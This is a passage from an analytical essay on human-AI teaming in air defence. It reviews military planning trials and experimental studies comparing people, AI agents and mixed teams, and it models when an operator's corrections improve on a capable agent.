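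The best-known figure for crews using the tools in MASH comes from one officer. Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and that with the tool it could do five or six in that time. That is about 10 minutes per task. Software in the earlier trials took seconds or at most a minute for its part, so the crew presumably spent most of the remaining time reading, checking and deciding. Practice may also have helped, since Sochia was comparing different weeks. Frost reported a remarkable increase in the number and quality of plans during the second week, but the developers were changing the software while the crews were learning to use it.

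When DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported on MASH, the analysis was unfinished. Ohlund said only that early trends resembled those of the previous trials, with much faster decisions.

The Air Force ran another two-week DASH trial in July 2026, under a crew leader from the Space Force. Henley reports that crews did runs with and without the companies' tools, which is the right comparison, but gives no results. Software measured each run as it happened, so operators and developers could see immediately how the tools affected the work. This feedback should help developers improve the tools quickly. Operators could also learn from it to do better without the tools, which would make later runs without them a less reliable baseline.

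The scenarios were also harder to mark. They included changes to the rules of engagement during the battle, and Ohlund said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. A judge can check whether a plan leaves an aircraft enough fuel to get home, but two experienced officers may disagree about whether to risk a tanker to save a damaged ship. In that case, a single figure like 97% would depend partly on which officer did the marking.

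## Mixed teams against their better member: evidence from other tasks

None of the air defence experiments described so far scored people alone, AI alone and a mixed team on the same attacks. The airport study has no success rate for the live team, and the DASH releases mostly compare software with crews. Researchers in other fields have made this three-way comparison many times, so their results are the best available evidence on whether a person adds anything to a capable agent.

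However, they have mostly studied teams of one person and one AI system. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 54 experiments, of which 34 used such a team. Only nine teamed one person with several agents. Six of these used two agents and three used five or more, as in the airport study. Two of those three used the same video game about space battles, and in the third a person taught drones how to move. The review covers only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it leaves out older work on supervising unmanned vehicles.

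Hughes and Habli sorted the experiments into types by features such as who leads and how much team members depend on each other. In the most common type, with 18 experiments, the AI recommends an answer and a person decides, for example when labelling images. In the second most common, with 11, three or more members do different jobs at the same time. Hughes and Habli question whether findings from one type apply to another. A result about labelling images probably applies better to an operator who approves proposed shots than to one who watches five drones.

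### Replacing people with agents one at a time

McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What is My Teammate?*, compared human-AI teams with all-human and all-AI teams in NeoCITIES, a simulation of a city's emergency services. Each team's three members dispatch police, fire and hazardous-materials units. A tanker collision, for example, needs a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck, and the team loses points if the vehicles arrive too late. The task resembles matching weapons to threats, but without an adversary trying to deceive the team.

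The researchers recruited 60 people online and trained an agent by reinforcement learning over 200,000 runs. Ten teams of each kind played five rounds of five minutes:

| Team | Score | Perceived team cognition (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | About half that of the mixed teams | 74.8 |
| Two people and one agent | About 17% below three agents | 43.8 |
| One person and two agents | About 17% below three agents | 43.0 |
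| Three agents | Highest | No people to ask |

Both kinds of mixed team showed augmentation but not synergy. On a scale where three agents score 100, the mixed teams scored about 83 and three people about 41. Replacing one agent with a person lowered the score by about 17 points, replacing a second made almost no difference, and replacing the third lowered it by about 40 more.

This is odd, because if people were worse dispatchers overall, replacing each agent with a person should have lowered the score. The reason may be that an agent handled hazardous materials in both kinds of mixed team. If people were especially bad at that job, the score would fall sharply only when a person took it over. McNeese and colleagues consider the three jobs equally important, but they did not rotate them to check.

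The participants had only a page of instructions and some short videos, so trained dispatchers might do much better. The participants also replaced agents instead of supervising them. A supervisor can leave a good agent alone, and the team then does as well as the agent. The 17% loss is therefore most relevant to an operator who takes over a whole job, such as flying one of the defending drones.

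The mixed teams also scored much higher on situation awareness than the all-human teams, and about the same as teams of three agents. But the researchers calculated this score from whether the right vehicles arrived in the right order and close together. That measures coordination, so the higher scores don't show that people in mixed teams knew more about what was going on.

Perceived team cognition, people's sense that their team shares an understanding of the task and of each other, fell by 31 points with the first agent and by less than 1 with the second. The abstract puts mixed teams "58% below" all-human ones, but the mixed teams' score of 43 is about 58% *of* the all-human teams' 74.8, so the fall is about 42%. Part of the fall was inevitable, because the questionnaire asks whether teammates listen well and express opinions, and the agents couldn't use the chat. But people in the better-performing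 teams felt less like part of a team, so an operator's impression of good teamwork may be a poor guide to how well the defence is working.

### What happens on average

In a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from 74 papers. Every experiment had scores for people alone, AI alone and both together. They converted each difference in scores to Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of −0.23 means 2.3 points worse.

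| Comparison | Average $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
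| The same, for creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people performed better with AI than alone, but the teams performed worse than their better member did alone. Teams outperformed that member when it was the person and did worse when it was the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. At classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

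Both teams had about the same room for improvement. If the errors were independent, the person and the AI would both be wrong on 12% of the hotel reviews and 5% of the birds. A team that always followed whichever was right would then score 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds, about 15 points above its better member in each case. The bird team actually scored 9 points above its better member, and the hotel team scored 4 points below. This supports the idea that the teams differed in how well people could tell who was right.

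Air defence often involves choosing between fixed options, such as whether a track is hostile and whether to fire, which is the less favourable kind of task for mixed teams. In the airport simulator, the agent was also stronger than the people. Writing a battle plan is closer to creating something, but the evidence for gains on that kind of task is weak because the confidence interval includes zero.

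The averages show little about agents that act unless someone stops them, because over 95% of the human-AI systems left the final decision to a person. The results also varied greatly, and almost none of the variation came from sampling error, so a particular air defence console could easily do much better or worse than the average.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because chance tends to inflate the better of two measured scores. Suppose the person, the AI and the team would each stop 80% of attacks in the long run, and the experiment measures each rate with a standard error of 4 points. The better of the person's and the AI's scores would average about 82%, so the team would appear to do about 2 points worse. This bias could account for some of the average loss, but not for the gains where the person was stronger.

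In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues repeated their analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different experiments. Teams again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53) and worse than the better member ($g$ = −0.35). Leaving out outlying experiments reduced the loss to $g$ = −0.20. The replication is encouraging but not fully independent, and AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers with only small human checks.

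In the newer analysis, teams did better relative to both the person alone (p = .005) and the better member (p = .031) when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. In the 2024 analysis, however, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was far from significant. Teams whose AI explained its output also had larger gains over the person alone in the newer analysis, but explanations made no significant difference in the older one. The researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, so these results are leads for new experiments more than established effects.

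### A person posing as an AI

A mixed team could also do badly because people behave differently when they think a teammate is a machine. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, tried to isolate this effect by having a human expert play the "AI". Three teammates in virtual reality flew a spacecraft through rings on its way back to Earth. One controlled thrust and the others controlled turning and tilt, and each had only a partial view.

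Ten teams had three ordinary participants each. In another twelve, two participants flew with "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI that could understand and talk to them. Alice was really an experimenter who knew the task well.

The teams with Alice flew through significantly fewer rings (p = .0001), although they included an expert. They did about as well as the others on easy courses but worse on intermediate and hard ones. This breakdown is hard to reconcile with such a clear overall difference. If the total is the sum of the three levels, a difference that clear would require teams that did well at one level to tend to do badly at another, which seems unlikely.

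The participants' behaviour also changed:

- They used their controls more often around each ring, although Alice used hers about as often as a human teammate did.
- They spoke less often and more briefly.
- Their pupils stayed wider throughout the approach to a ring, which Qin and colleagues interpret as higher arousal. In all-human teams, the pupils widened and narrowed in a clearer pattern.

The researchers suggest that the extra control actions and the reduced communication lowered performance. The extra control actions may have contributed, but people also have to correct more when the spacecraft is already off course. Reduced communication can't be the whole explanation, because all-human teams also did better in the trials where nobody was allowed to speak (p = .0016).

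Participants came to see Alice as more helpful and trustworthy over the three sessions, but their teams still did worse. An operator's trust may therefore not be enough to fix a team's coordination.

The experiment rules out poor software as the cause, since there was no software teammate. It does not completely isolate the effect of believing that Alice was an AI, because she was an expert trained to behave consistently and may have adapted less to the others than a fellow beginner would. The researchers also ran the all-human teams first and then recruited new people for the teams with Alice. A cleaner test would use the same expert in every team and randomly tell half of the participants that their teammate was an AI.

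### Learning which agent to rely on

An operator working with several agents has to work out which of them caused a bad result. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this in a naval game with 26 people. Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending an aircraft carrier and attacking the enemy's. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many should defend and another how many should attack. Players saw the final score only at the end of the game, which lasted up to seven minutes.

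The timing of the defence affected the score most. An aircraft lasted at most two minutes after launch, so it was better to send defenders late and a few at a time. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once, as soon as the enemy arrived. The players therefore needed to overrule it, but after a bad game they often kept the same defence and delayed their attack instead. They made this change much less often after a good game.

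Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser, but they inferred this from what the players changed and did not ask them whom they blamed. The researchers consider it plausible that the players knew the defence was failing and held back attackers as a reserve. In that case, the players would have identified the problem correctly but chosen a poor remedy. An air defence crew could make either mistake if one program identifies targets, another assigns weapons, and the crew sees the result only when an intruder gets through.

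In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning about an agent beforehand helps people use it better. Sixty people played a surveillance game in which each flew one aircraft and could give orders to an agent flying another. They had to identify targets, then fly within range of the hostile ones' weapons to identify those weapons. The agent's aircraft could take more damage than the person's.

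One group read a six-page description of the agent, another had a practice round with it, and the third had neither. People in the first two groups were more likely to send the agent to identify weapons, the more dangerous job. The third group worked out the same strategy in later rounds. The groups' average scores were almost the same, at 1,287 with the description, 1,295 with the practice round and 1,275 with neither.

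The description seems to have made some people too cautious. They left all the dangerous work to the agent. This reliably earned about 1,300 points but missed the bonus for finishing early, because the agent couldn't identify every weapon in time. People who had practised with the agent were more willing to let it choose its own targets, but they reported more effort and frustration on the NASA-TLX than the other groups. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a description with practice, which is sensible, but they did not test it.

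Seven participants gave the agent so many waypoints that they neglected their own aircraft, and they often became overwhelmed or took heavy damage. An operator who corrects defending drones by setting waypoints could make the same mistake, and nothing in the airport interface prevents it.

### When a person should add to a capable agent

Whether corrections help depends on how well the person chooses them and how good the agent already is. Suppose the agent alone stops a share $A$ of attacks. The person turns a share $c$ of its failures into successes and a share $f$ of its successes into failures. The team's success rate is then

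$$M = A + c(1-A) - fA$$

and the team beats the agent when

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{A}{1-A}$$

If an agent stops 80% of attacks, the operator must rescue its failures at no less than four times the rate at which she spoils its successes, or the team will do worse than the agent alone. If the agent stops 95%, the ratio rises to 19, so an operator who rescues half of its failures can spoil at most 2.6% of its successes. This could be one reason teams in the meta-analysis lost most when the AI was stronger.

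The calculation changes if the agent's errors are especially costly. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that it may be worth keeping people involved when they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. If each of the agent's failures does $k$ times as much harm as a success that the person spoils, the condition becomes

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{A}{k(1-A)}$$

Suppose 95% of an agent's proposed shots are right and the rest are at friendly aircraft, and hitting a friendly aircraft is ten times as bad as blocking a good shot. The required ratio falls from 19 to 1.9, which a person could plausibly achieve. In a heavy missile attack, though, blocking a good shot might be ten times as bad as a mistaken one, which would raise the ratio to 190.

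The person can correct the agent's failures only if they have information it lacks or notice something it misses. Real operators, who have other sources such as the flight schedule, probably meet this condition more often than participants who see only the agent's radar picture.

She also needs enough time to judge which of them is right. The meta-analysis is a weak guide here because time pressure wasn't one of the 11 features the researchers compared across experiments. Someone who is good at spotting the AI's mistakes with a minute to examine a photograph of a bird may be bad at it with ten seconds before an impact. Corrections are therefore more likely to help while she is planning a defence than in the last moments of an interception.

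Dividing the work reduces the need for such quick judgements. In air defence, people could do much of their part before an attack, for example by ruling out friendly aircraft as targets, and leave the interceptions to the agent. The evidence that dividing the work makes teams perform better is still exploratory, and a plan made in advance can be wrong by the time the attack comes.

The disruption in the piloting experiment is most likely to recur where people and agents steer the same vehicle or depend on each other's movements from second to second. An operator who approves targets for a separate drone has less reason to overcorrect.

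Finally, the person needs feedback that links a result to the decision that caused it. Players in the naval game saw a result every few minutes and still changed the wrong thing. Real crews see far fewer attacks, so they would have to learn from exercises, ideally by replaying an attack and changing one agent's decisions at a time.
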